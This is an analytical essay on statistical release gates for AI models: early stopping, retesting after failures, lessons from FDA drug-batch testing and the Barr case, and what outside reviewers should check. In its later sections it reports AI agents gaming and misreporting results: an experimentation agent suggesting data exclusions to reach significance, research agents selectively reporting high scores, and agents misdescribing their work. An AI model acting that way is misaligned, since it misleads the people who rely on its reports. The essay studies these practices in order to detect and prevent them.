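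Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of score (pass/fail, ratings and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten runs per task. He completed all the runs and then calculated the score optstop would have reported if it had stopped the test early. Stopping early would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs, or 81% on average. For pass/fail tests, the kind in the running example, the range was 59% to 84%. Evaluations with fewer tasks or runs would probably skip a smaller share. The early scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

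Stopping on precision is much safer than stopping on a favorable result. A team that extends the evaluation until the model passes gives it another chance after every result that blocks release, whereas optstop would stop at a precise estimate whether it was 15% or 5%. If the team makes one release decision when optstop stops, a model near the limit gets only one chance to pass.

The stopping time still depends on the results, because pass-rate estimates become precise faster when the rate is near 0% or 100%. In a simplified version with a uniform prior and one run per task, the interval for a model with no failures narrows to five points after 68 tasks. For a model that fails 10% of tasks, this takes about 680. Lucky evaluations therefore tend to end sooner than unlucky ones, though the effect on the false-release rate should be small if the gate uses a 10% limit and allows only one decision.

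Early stopping is riskier when the limit is close to zero. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a model that succeeds at 1% of attack tasks has a 50% chance of failing 68 tasks in a row. To guard against this, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In the simplified version, a model with no successes then has to complete 348 tasks before testing stops, and a model with a 1% success rate has only a 3% chance of failing all of them. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately.

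The extra caution applies only to low scores. If an evaluation counts correct answers as successes, a model that passes 99% of tasks scores too high for the extra caution to apply, and the team may miss rare failures. A team that cares about those failures could instead score each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, so that the extra caution applies when the failure rate is low.

Optstop is meant to produce a narrow interval, which is different from limiting the error rate. Pilditch justifies the early stopping by the principle that Bayesian conclusions do not depend on the stopping rule, but notes that the principle does not strictly apply to the calculation for individual tasks, because the prior in that calculation changes with the data. In a simulation of the statistical model for groups of pass/fail tasks, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. If half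 of the misses made a model look safer than it was, a gate that relied on these intervals could release about 10% of the models just over its limit.

A narrow interval may also fail to settle the decision. If it runs from 6% to 11%, the estimate is as precise as the team asked for, but the gate still blocks the model. Adding tasks then would again be an extension after a failed result. A team that wants both the savings and an error limit can use optstop to decide when to stop and an e-value to decide whether to release. The e-value would use only the first run of each task, since repeated runs are not independent draws from the task population.

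## Deciding what to do with a failed result

Unless the plan provides for an extension, a blocked result ends the evaluation of that model. The exception is a faulty measurement, such as a task with a wrong answer key. After a blocked result, the team therefore first checks for faults, using criteria that it wrote before the test and applies to passed tasks as well as failed ones. What it does next depends on what it finds:

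- If the team proves a fault, it corrects or replaces the affected results and applies the original release rule to the corrected set.
- If it finds no fault, the result stands and the model stays blocked.
- If it suspects a fault but cannot prove one, the plan's default applies, which for a release gate is normally no release.
- If developers change the model, the new version is a new candidate and needs fresh tasks.

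Drug makers have long experience with a similar procedure.

### Failed tests of drug batches

When a drug batch's laboratory test result falls outside the accepted range, the manufacturer has to work out whether the cause is a problem with the batch or with the test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a procedure for doing this with chemical tests in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022).

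The laboratory first looks for errors in its own work. A supervisor goes through the method with the analyst and checks the raw data, calculations and instruments, if possible before anyone discards the test solutions. If they find no clear error, the manufacturer's quality unit reviews how the batch was made and may order more tests under a predefined procedure.

A retest uses another portion of the original sample, for example to check whether the analyst diluted the first portion incorrectly. A resample uses other units from the batch, which makes sense if the original sample turns out not to represent the batch.

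FDA inspectors found that some firms repeated a test until the batch passed and then disregarded the failures. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. It recommends that firms set a maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and stick to it whatever the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last allowed retest, the firm rejects the batch or holds it for further investigation.

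A retest replaces the original result only if the laboratory has clearly identified an error, and even then the firm keeps the original data. Without such an error, passing retests do not justify discarding the failure, and the firm must report and consider every result.

The firm also cannot pass a batch by averaging the failed result with retests. Suppose a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the labeled amount, and the first test gives 89%. Retests of 90% and 91% bring the average up to 90%, which is within the range, but the FDA points out that these retests tend to confirm the original failure. The three results have a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound of 88.3%, so they do not show that the batch reaches 90%. The average also does not show how much the results vary. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% average 90% too, but their lower bound is 67.7%.

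The FDA sometimes allows a manufacturer to release a batch after an inconclusive investigation. In its example, the first result is 89.5% and seven retests fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory finds no error, the production records show nothing unusual, and other tests of the batch agree with the retests. The quality unit might then conclude that the first result did not reflect the batch's quality, although the FDA says it should err on the side of caution.

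### The Barr Laboratories case

Much of this approach goes back to *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc.*, a lawsuit against a drug maker. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled on it in February 1993.

The government argued that one failing result should be enough to reject a batch unless the firm could show the result was invalid. Barr counted a batch as failed only if further tests confirmed the first result. The judge, Alfred Wolin, accepted neither position. He called the government's view extreme, because one bad tablet in a million tested would be enough to reject a batch. He also rejected Barr's rule for unexplained failures. Under that rule, two more analysts retested the sample, and the firm released the batch if both retests and the average of all three results were within the range. He wrote that the right amount of retesting depends on the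 history of the product and the batch, and that a firm's procedure must set a point at which testing ends.

His decisions on individual batches show how this worked. In one batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets tested contained only 64.8% of the intended codeine. Barr tested 50 more tablets, all of which passed, and released the batch. The official test in effect allowed a second stage of 20 more tablets if one of the first ten fell slightly outside the range of 85% to 115%, but not if it fell below 75%. Barr had no reason to think the first ten tablets were unrepresentative, so the court ordered a recall.

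In another case, Barr documented an analyst's error and repeated the test with the correct standards, and the court let the batch stay on the market. The court also stopped distribution of 24 products until Barr completed new studies of its manufacturing processes, but it declined to shut the company down.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

The laboratory practices of limiting retests, keeping a full record and requiring proof of an error before discarding a result also apply to AI evaluations. AI teams can investigate more thoroughly than most laboratories because they can keep a complete transcript of each run and an exact copy of the model.

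The FDA's example of release after an inconclusive investigation applies less well to adding evaluation tasks. The seven retests have a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and the first result is 9.5 points below their average. All eight tests measured the same well-mixed material, so such a large gap suggests that something went wrong in the first test, even if nobody can find out what.

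A model with a 1% failure rate fails exactly one of 29 tasks 21.9% of the time, so a single failure is not an anomaly and there may be nothing to explain. Passing the other tasks does not cast doubt on the failure either, because the model may be able to do some tasks but not others.

The closer parallel is a test of whether the tablets in a batch contain equal amounts of the drug, like the one in the codeine case. The laboratory uses this test to measure differences between tablets. The FDA says firms cannot use outlier tests in such cases, because an odd value may be an accurate result from an uneven batch.

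Footnotes in the Barr ruling suggest that seven passes out of eight might be enough to overcome a failure, though five out of six would not. According to *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007), a number of companies then adopted a "seven replicate rule", which the article says has no scientific foundation. If an AI team used this rule with the 29-task plan and released a model after one failure and seven further passes, its false-release rate would be

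4.7% + 15.2% × 0.9⁷ = 12.0%.

Rerunning the failed task has a similar effect. In a drug laboratory, variation between retests of a uniform sample comes mainly from the measurement. But when a model passes a task on one run and fails it on the next, the model itself is inconsistent, and users will encounter that inconsistency too. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, a model with a 10% failure rate has a 45% chance of passing a rerun after failing the first run. Releasing the model after one successful rerun raises the false-release rate to 11.5%.

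### What counts as a fault

The FDA lets a firm discard a result only if it documents an event that can reasonably explain that result. A team evaluating a model can apply the same standard. For example, a web browser crash is no reason to discard a run if the model never needed the browser.

METR's 2024 guidelines on eliciting a model's capabilities list many possible faults. METR distinguishes "spurious" failures, which have little to do with what a model can do and are easy to fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. It also describes tradeoffs, where a correction would help with some tasks and hurt with others. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses, but the examples are useful for writing criteria in advance.

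| Problem | Evidence | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Broken task | The instructions are ambiguous, or a necessary file is missing | Removes the task, whether the model passed or failed, and runs the next one on the list |
| Scoring error | The score contradicts the written criteria | Corrects the score and checks every other task for the same error |
| Infrastructure failure | The log shows a crash or a wrong time limit | Fixes the cause and repeats every affected run |
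| Refusal | The model declines to attempt the task | Counts a failure if the gate requires the model to do such tasks; in a test of dangerous capabilities, treats the ability as unmeasured |
| Weak elicitation | Poor prompts or tools hold the model back | In a test of dangerous capabilities, improves the setup on separate tasks before testing again; otherwise, lets the result stand if users will get the same setup |

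Refusals and weak elicitation need different treatment in the two kinds of gate because the gates measure different things. If a customer asks for a working program and gets a refusal, the model has failed. But in a test of whether the model can carry out a cyberattack, a refusal is weak evidence that it can't. METR counts refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of further training is likely to remove them.

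As in the written plan, the reviewer who decides whether to replace a task should not see the score or know whether the model passed, though they may need the relevant logs.

The FDA says analysts should not finish a test that they already expect to invalidate. Likewise, an AI team that notices a broken tool during a run should stop and record the problem right away. If the team waits for the score, it can keep the result if the model passes and mention the broken tool only if the model fails.

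### Looking for faults only in unwelcome results

A one-sided search for faults biases the result even if every fault it finds is real. Suppose a model truly fails 10% of tasks, and the automated judge misses a fifth of those failures (2% of all tasks) but wrongly fails the model on another 2% of tasks. These errors cancel out, so the recorded failure rate is still 10%.

After a result blocks release, the team reviews only the failed tasks and correctly fixes every wrong score among them. Tasks wrongly scored as passes keep those scores, so the recorded failure rate falls to 8%. The table shows how often this model passes the gate with 29 tasks and no failures allowed, and with 1,000 tasks and up to 84 failures allowed.

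| Tasks reviewed | Average recorded failure rate | Release with 29 tasks | Release with 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.7% | just under 5% |
| Failed tasks only | 8% | 8.9% | about 70% |
| All tasks | 10% | 4.7% | just under 5% |

The damage is greater in the larger test because it measures the biased rate more precisely. Reviewing every result takes little work when there are 29 tasks. With 1,000, the team can review all the failures and a random sample of the passes, then use the errors in the sample to estimate how many undeserved passes remain. The confidence bound then has to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.

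Drug testing has a similar blind spot, since a result within the accepted range does not trigger the investigation that a failed result does. However, the FDA warns firms to be careful with results that are low but still acceptable, because the firm may not have made the batch properly.

The bias is reversed in tests of dangerous capabilities, where the developer wants the model to fail. METR tells evaluators to look for spurious failures in these tests. Correcting such failures makes the model look more capable and its release less likely. The search is also one-sided, but it cannot raise the false-release rate.

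Suppose a model completes none of 29 attack tasks, but five of the runs crashed. Only 24 runs are valid, and a model that can complete 10% of such tasks would fail all 24 8.0% of the time. That is above the 5% limit, so the team has to repeat the five runs before it can release the model. Without searching for crashed runs, the team would have counted those five as evidence that the model was safe.

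METR also says evaluators should not lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat, and it treats a much lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. If a model seems to have memorized a solution, evaluators should collect specific evidence before excluding the task. METR recommends that evaluators explain every failed run, which lets an outside reviewer check the explanations against the transcripts.

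### When the investigation finds nothing

With a small test, most investigations of good models should find nothing, because chance alone blocks so many of them.

*A History of the OOS Problem* objects to the Barr ruling's requirement that laboratories investigate before any retest. Manufacturers often set a drug's accepted range at two standard deviations on either side of the average, so about 5% of results from good batches fall outside it by chance. The article argues that requiring an investigation each time creates extra work and a strong desire to blame the laboratory. Firms can then test a product into compliance by claiming one laboratory error after another. The article recommends that analysts instead retest first, using the known variability of the product and the test to calculate how many retests they need.

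The objection justifies planning for bad luck, but not retesting without a plan. A team that expects chance failures can use a larger test or plan a second stage in advance, as in the design with 35 tasks and 13 more after one failure. With a second stage, a chance failure automatically leads to more tasks, and nobody has to find fault with the first result. If the model does not qualify for release after the planned tasks, it stays blocked.

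The team can still investigate why the model failed. The FDA sets no limit on testing a rejected batch to find the cause of the failure, because the results cannot reverse the rejection. An AI team can likewise run hundreds of variations of a failed task to understand a weakness, as long as it does not use the results to justify releasing the same model.

Unproven suspicions are harder to deal with. A reviewer may think that a task was unfair but be unable to say why, or a log may be missing. If the plan lets the team discard a failure whenever there is doubt, the team will nearly always find a reason to doubt it. Blocking the release in these cases will delay some good models, but a team with a firm limit on false releases has to accept that delay. The team can reduce the number of such cases by checking before the test that its software saves complete logs.

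Senior managers may decide to release a blocked model because of other evidence. If they do, they should record that they overrode the gate, since reporting a pass would hide the failed result from anyone who later reviews the decision.

### A changed model is a new candidate

Developers often respond to a failure by improving the model. Similarly, US drug regulations allow a firm to reprocess a failed batch, but the reprocessed material must meet all the relevant standards before the firm can use it.

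Developers also have to rerun the whole test after retraining a model, because fixing one weakness can create another. If the gate covers the complete system, they have to do the same after changing the system prompt, tools or safeguards.

The new version also needs fresh tasks. Once developers know which tasks the old model failed, they can train the new one on those tasks or close variations. It may then pass all the old tasks and still fail 10% of new ones. METR says developers should not train models on solutions to the evaluation tasks. Even without such training, choosing among retrained versions by their scores on the old tasks favors versions that happen to do well on those tasks.

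Even with fresh tasks, every new version that misses the requirement adds another chance of a false release, just as repeated attempts by an unchanged model do. Each test is valid for the version tested, but a team could exploit this by making trivial changes and trying again.

To prevent this, the team can set one error limit for the whole series. It could allow a false-release rate of 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second, 0.625% for the third, and keep halving the limit for each later version. These limits add up to no more than 5%, however many versions the team submits. If no failures are allowed, the first version needs 36 tasks, the second 42 and the third 49. Each further version needs only six or seven more tasks than the last, but good models become somewhat less likely to pass. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 70% chance of passing all 36 tasks and a 61% chance of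 passing all 49.

### Further testing in developers' frameworks

The leading developers' safety frameworks mostly concern dangerous capabilities, and they leave more to judgment than the gate in the running example. Microsoft's framework, for example, uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve developers' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers nine elements, including when developers evaluate their models and when they halt deployment. None of the nine is a limit on further testing after a warning.

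Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It recommends that developers instead make a strong argument that their models are safe. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The policy's assessment procedures do not limit how many further tests can inform that decision.

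An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a further test for models that had passed a capability threshold. The company could deploy such a model only after adding the required safeguards and carrying out a "follow-up capability assessment", so a good result in the follow-up was not enough on its own for release.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the company's own assessments of dangerous capability levels, its efforts to elicit the model's abilities, and tests by outside organizations. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Google's assessment could not rule out various thresholds. He also quotes Google's statement that the results of its adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", and complains that he could not tell what many of the scores in the safety report meant. To estimate an error rate,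 outsiders need to know the threshold and how often the developer tested against it.

In one documented case at OpenAI, testing continued after a warning. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks with little or no human guidance.

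According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI kept evaluating the model before reaching a final decision. Meanwhile, it tightened security and paused any work with Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent organizations test the model before deployment.

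It is right to restrict the model first and then continue testing, because a mistaken warning then causes a delay but does not expose anyone to the danger. But if good results in the later tests can lift the restrictions, those tests give the model another way to be released. The article does not mention any limit on these tests or specify which results would be enough to rule out the Critical level.

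OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Later that August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, a model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from there to public release. The company also says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A required review makes it harder to release a model based on one late result, but the reviewers still need to know how many tests came before it.

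New models can make old tests useless, so developers can reasonably avoid specifying every follow-up test years in advance. They can still set limits once a warning appears. The FDA recommends this for the rare cases in which a firm goes beyond its planned retests. Before testing continues, the firm writes a protocol that describes the additional tests and how it will handle the data, and the quality unit must approve the protocol. For an AI developer, such a protocol would not restore the original error limit, but it would limit how far the error rate could rise. With one more independent test at the same 5% limit, for example, the total error rate cannot exceed 9.75%.

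## Judging a result that was extended without a plan

Sometimes a reviewer learns about an extension only after the team has reported its result. Suppose a team reports one failure in 46 tasks, with a p-value of 4.8%. The run logs later show that the team stopped at 29 tasks with one failure, then added 17 more.

The 4.8% false-release rate applies only to a team that would have run all 46 tasks regardless of the early results. This team gave the model a second chance after it failed, which raises the rate to 7.2%, or higher if the team would have extended the evaluation again after another blocked result.

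No new analysis of the same 46 results can bring the error rate back to 5%. Whatever statistical method the team chooses, the new analysis will either leave the model blocked or lead to its release, and release adds 2.5 percentage points to the 4.7 that the first test has already used.

### Keeping the block or reporting a corrected rate

The simplest response is to keep the block, which restores the 4.7% rate of the original plan. The blocked model may well be good. That is a reason to consider a new test, but not to accept the old result.

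The team can also report the result with a corrected error rate. Sagarin, Ambler and Lee (2014), in *An Ethical Approach to Peeking at Data*, developed the augmented p-value for researchers who have already added data to a disappointing study. They calculate that one round of added data raises a 5% error rate to at most 9.75%, and typically to between 5.64% and 8.83%. Their maximum is lower than the 11.5% given earlier because they treat the size of the extension as fixed, while the 11.5% applies when researchers choose the size after seeing the first result.

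The augmented p-value is a range, because nobody knows for certain which results would have led to an extension. The lower end applies if the researchers would have extended only after results at least as good as the worst one they did extend. The upper end applies if they would have extended after any result that missed the significance limit. A reviewer can calculate the range with the R function *paugmented* (2019), using the sample size of each round (29 and 17 tasks in the running example), the largest p-value at any look (19.9%), the final p-value (4.8%) and the significance limit (5%).

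Adding up the exact probabilities is more accurate for a count of failures. If 17 tasks was the only possible extension, both ends of the range are 7.2%, because a model with two failures in the first 29 tasks could not have passed at 46. If the team would have extended once and chosen the number of added tasks to suit the first result, the rate could be as high as 11.2%. An honest report would therefore give one failure in 46 tasks and a false-release rate of 7.2% to 11.2%, assuming no further extensions.

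Sagarin and colleagues argue that this kind of disclosure turns a questionable practice into an ethical one. Disclosure may be enough for a journal article, but a disclosed error rate of 7.2% still exceeds a release gate's 5% limit.

### Running a stricter test on fresh tasks

A separate test can give the model another chance at a modest cost in error. The reviewer sets aside the 46 old results and requires the model to pass 44 new tasks without a failure. A model with a 10% failure rate does so 0.97% of the time (0.9⁴⁴). Counting its first chance to pass, the false-release rate for the whole procedure is

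4.7% + 95.3% × 0.97% = 5.6%.

This is still above 5%, but much closer to it than 7.2% is. Because the 29-task plan left 0.3 percentage points unused, an even stricter test can stay within the original limit.

| Fresh test | False release, fresh test alone | False release, whole procedure | Release of a 1% model by the fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 tasks, no failures | 4.7% | 9.2% | 74.7% |
| 44 tasks, no failures | 0.97% | 5.6% | 64.3% |
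| 64 tasks, one failure | 0.96% | 5.6% | 86.5% |
| 56 tasks, no failures | 0.27% | 4.97% | 57.0% |
| 77 tasks, one failure | 0.29% | 4.98% | 82.0% |

The 77-task test is the best choice if the team has the resources to run it, because it keeps to the original limit and still allows most good models to be released. The 44-task test needs fewer resources but blocks a 1% model more than a third of the time, so the team is quite likely to be tempted again to add tasks after a failure. The team should agree in writing beforehand that no further test will follow.

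These totals assume that a pooled result like one in 46 never leads to release. If reviewers discover only half of such extensions, the other half still lead to release and add about 1.3 percentage points to the error rate. A strict repair after discovery therefore lowers the error rate only slightly for a developer whose extensions usually go unnoticed.

The tasks have to be new, as they do for a retrained model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that when developers tune prompts on benchmark questions and then report the best prompt's score on those same questions, the score can be too optimistic and can change the conclusion about which system to deploy. The evidence came from simulations and from experiments on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

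A team might instead try to rescue the result by recalculating it as an e-value, since e-values allow open-ended testing. With the multipliers used earlier, one failure in 46 tasks gives an e-value of 7.3, well short of the 20 needed for release. Even a bet on a failure rate of one in 46, chosen afterwards to fit the data, gives only 9.3. The model could reach 20 by passing 11 more tasks, but the 5% guarantee holds only if the team uses the e-value from the first task. This team would have released the model if it had passed all of the first 29 tasks, and switching methods later doesn't remove the chance of a false release at that point. Including that chance, the false-release rate is about 5.9%, as in the earlier calculation.

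### How common unplanned extensions are

The best-known figures come from the 2012 survey of psychologists by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, mentioned earlier. In one group, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. In a second group, whose honesty affected a donation to charity, 58% did. Only 36% of the psychologists invited to take the survey responded.

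Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, object that the share of people who have ever done something does not measure how often they do it. They also consider the question ambiguous because it does not distinguish between adding data to the same study and starting a new one. In their own survey, 1,138 German psychologists reported whether they had ever used each of ten questionable practices and, if so, in what share of their published findings. On average, the proportion who had ever used a practice was about five times its estimated frequency across findings. The frequency is more relevant to a reviewer judging a single result, although both surveys depend on respondents' memory and honesty.

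Online experiments leave better records. In an A/B test, a company shows visitors different versions of a webpage and compares their responses. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, analyzed 2,101 such experiments. They compared results just below and just above a significance threshold to check whether experimenters became more likely to stop on the day a result crossed it. They estimate that about 73% of experimenters stopped when a positive effect reached 90% confidence, which amounts to extending a test until its result is good enough. They also estimate that this raised the share of false discoveries among the affected experiments from 33% to 40%.

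An earlier version of the study, *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, gives more detail and a lower estimate of 57%, which was not limited to positive effects. The experiments began in April 2014 on the Optimizely platform, which labeled a version a "winner" once it crossed the default threshold, so some users may simply have followed the software's advice. The researchers measured visitor engagement, the platform's default goal, but did not know whether it was each experiment's main goal.

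A later study of another platform, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, found almost the opposite. It covers 2,270 experiments by 242 firms and uses each experiment's designated target metric. If users were adjusting their experiments to reach significance, the p-values should show unusual patterns around the standard thresholds. The researchers found "essentially no evidence" of this, and their simulations suggest that they would have detected even a modest effect. They mention learning within firms and economic incentives as possible reasons for the difference from academic research. This result may not carry over to release gates, because an AI developer can profit from releasing a model that narrowly misses its requirement, whereas a retailer gains little from a useless change to its website.

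Extensions may not be the main source of wrong conclusions, even where they are common. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimates that 18% to 25% of website results significant at the 5% level are false, mostly because about 70% of the tested changes have no effect. Similarly, the share of a release gate's passes that are wrong depends on how many of the candidates truly meet its standard.

None of these studies covers AI evaluations. The closest recent evidence is about AI agents that run or analyze experiments, and it is mixed. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff interpret A/B tests. In "a number of sessions" the agent recommended ways to make results look significant, such as removing readings from unfavorable days. One user asked it to look for valid reasons to exclude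 a date because excluding it would make the result significant. Meta now audits completed sessions for several such practices, including extending an experiment after seeing its results, but does not say how often the audits find them.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that carry out research projects on their own, using an artificial task that could not have appeared in their training data. Both systems chose which experiments to report based partly on test scores, favoring high ones even when training or validation scores were weak. This selective reporting has an effect similar to running several tests and keeping the best result.

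*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which reviewers read the agents' raw model calls and all their code, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped marketable claims in favor of negative results, although 7 of 11 people had expected them to manipulate or cherry-pick results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents misreport their experiments. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites several studies in which agents' reports misdescribed their work, but says that nobody has measured how much of this is selective reporting and how much is invention. A reviewer should therefore not rely on an agent's own summary of the tests it ran.

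### What an outside reviewer should check

A reviewer often can't tell from the reported numbers alone whether a team extended its test. If the one failure came in the first 29 tasks, the results look the same whether the team planned 46 tasks from the start or planned 29 and added 17 later. The reviewer needs records of what the team decided and when.

The order of the results can sometimes show that a team did not add tasks in response to a failure. If the only failure came among the last 17 of 46 tasks, the first 29 had none, and a team following the 29-task plan would have stopped there. When a fixed 46-task plan produces exactly one failure, it falls among the last 17 tasks 37% of the time.

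Several reports from the same team provide more evidence than one. If the team always runs 46 tasks, a model that fails 1% of tasks will have no failures 63% of the time, so some reports should show 46 tasks with no failures. If instead every result with no failures has 29 tasks and every result with one failure has 46, the team is extending after failures, though it may have planned to do so.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Records that settle it |
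|---|---|---|
| An odd number of tasks, such as 46 with one failure or 61 with two | These are the smallest fixed plans that allow one or two failures | Job logs that show whether the team started all the tasks together or in batches |
| A p-value just under 5% | The smallest fixed plans all have p-values between 4.7% and 4.9% | A dated calculation of the number of tasks |
| An undated plan | Poor record-keeping | The file's version history, or a time-stamped copy held by someone outside the team |
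| Longer tests only after failures | A staged plan | The original plan and every past result for the gate, including immediate passes |
| Missing run numbers, or more model usage than the reported tasks explain | Crashes or practice runs | Usage and billing records, with logs of every abandoned run |

A p-value just under the limit is much weaker evidence of a problem here than in psychology, because a team that uses the smallest possible test will always get such a p-value when the model only just passes. Missing runs are more serious. If usage records show about 75 tasks behind a report of 46, the team may have failed a 29-task test, discarded it and run a new 46-task test. That extra chance raises the false-release rate to 9.3%, even though the 46-task test was valid on its own.

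The reviewer should also put these questions to the team:

- How many tasks had you committed to when the first run started?
- Who saw any results before you decided to run the last tasks?
- What would you have done if the model had failed one of the 17 added tasks?
- What other tests have you run on this model or its earlier versions, including any you abandoned?
- Did you drop, rerun or rescore any task, and did the person who decided know the score?

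The reviewer can answer most of these questions using logs with reliable timestamps. Logs can't show what the team would have done after another failure, but the team's past evaluations may. If the team has ever extended a test twice, the reviewer should not assume that it would have stopped after one extension this time. If the records are missing, the reviewer should treat 4.8% as the lowest possible error rate and keep the model blocked.

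Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help a language model find methodological flaws in the work of the automated research systems. The model judged correctly 51% of the time with the final paper alone, about as well as guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. The flaws included poor choices of benchmark and metric as well as selective reporting, so the figures don't apply directly to extensions. They do suggest that a reviewer who sees only the final report will miss a lot, and that an automated check of the logs should not be the only check.

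Developers also control most of their own logs. Records held by others, such as a cloud provider's bills or a plan the team deposited in an outside repository before testing, are harder to alter.

### Reproducibility standards for safety claims

An outside reviewer can count on getting all this only if the developer has to provide it. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, should impose such a duty on papers that make safety claims about the most capable models. They argue that claims with higher stakes now come with weaker evidence, the reverse of the usual relationship. Researchers can rerun an ordinary benchmark result, but developers often withhold the material needed to check a claim that a model is safe enough to release.

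Under their proposal, authors would list each safety claim, the evidence needed to evaluate it, and which version of the model they tested under what conditions. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

- **Public:** The authors release everything that others need to rerun the evaluation.
- **Controlled:** Independent reviewers examine sensitive material in confidence and publish a statement on whether it is adequate.
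- **Restricted:** The authors cannot share the material even in confidence, so they may mention the claim as context but cannot use it to justify a release.

Release gates could usefully apply the restricted tier's principle that a claim should become weaker when nobody outside can check it. A team that cannot show when it chose its number of tasks could still publish its counts, but not the 4.8% error rate.

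Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the objection that strict rules would drive companies to publish elsewhere. They reply that companies want the credibility of peer review, and that if a company can't satisfy even confidential reviewers, that is some reason to doubt its claim. This is plausible for research papers, but a company doesn't need a conference paper to release a model, so the proposal would not cover evaluations that appear only in the company's own documents. It would also start slowly, with a checklist in the first year and a confidential panel for at most five papers in the second.

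The larger gap is that the checklist has no question about whether a team added tasks after a first result. Its five questions are whether a paper makes a safety claim, which tier applies, whether the authors have provided the prompts and scoring rules, what the claim covers, and whether they report uncertainty. The team that extended from 29 to 46 tasks could answer all five satisfactorily. It could share every task, name the exact model version, and report a 95% upper limit of 9.9% on the failure rate. Another laboratory could rerun the 46 tasks and get the same result without learning that the team had first stopped at 29.

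A sixth question would fill the gap: when did the authors set the number of tasks, and what other tests did they run? The answer is rarely sensitive. A developer that has to keep its cyberattack tasks secret can still publish how many it planned, how many it ran and the dates it ran them, and a confidential reviewer can check those details against the logs.
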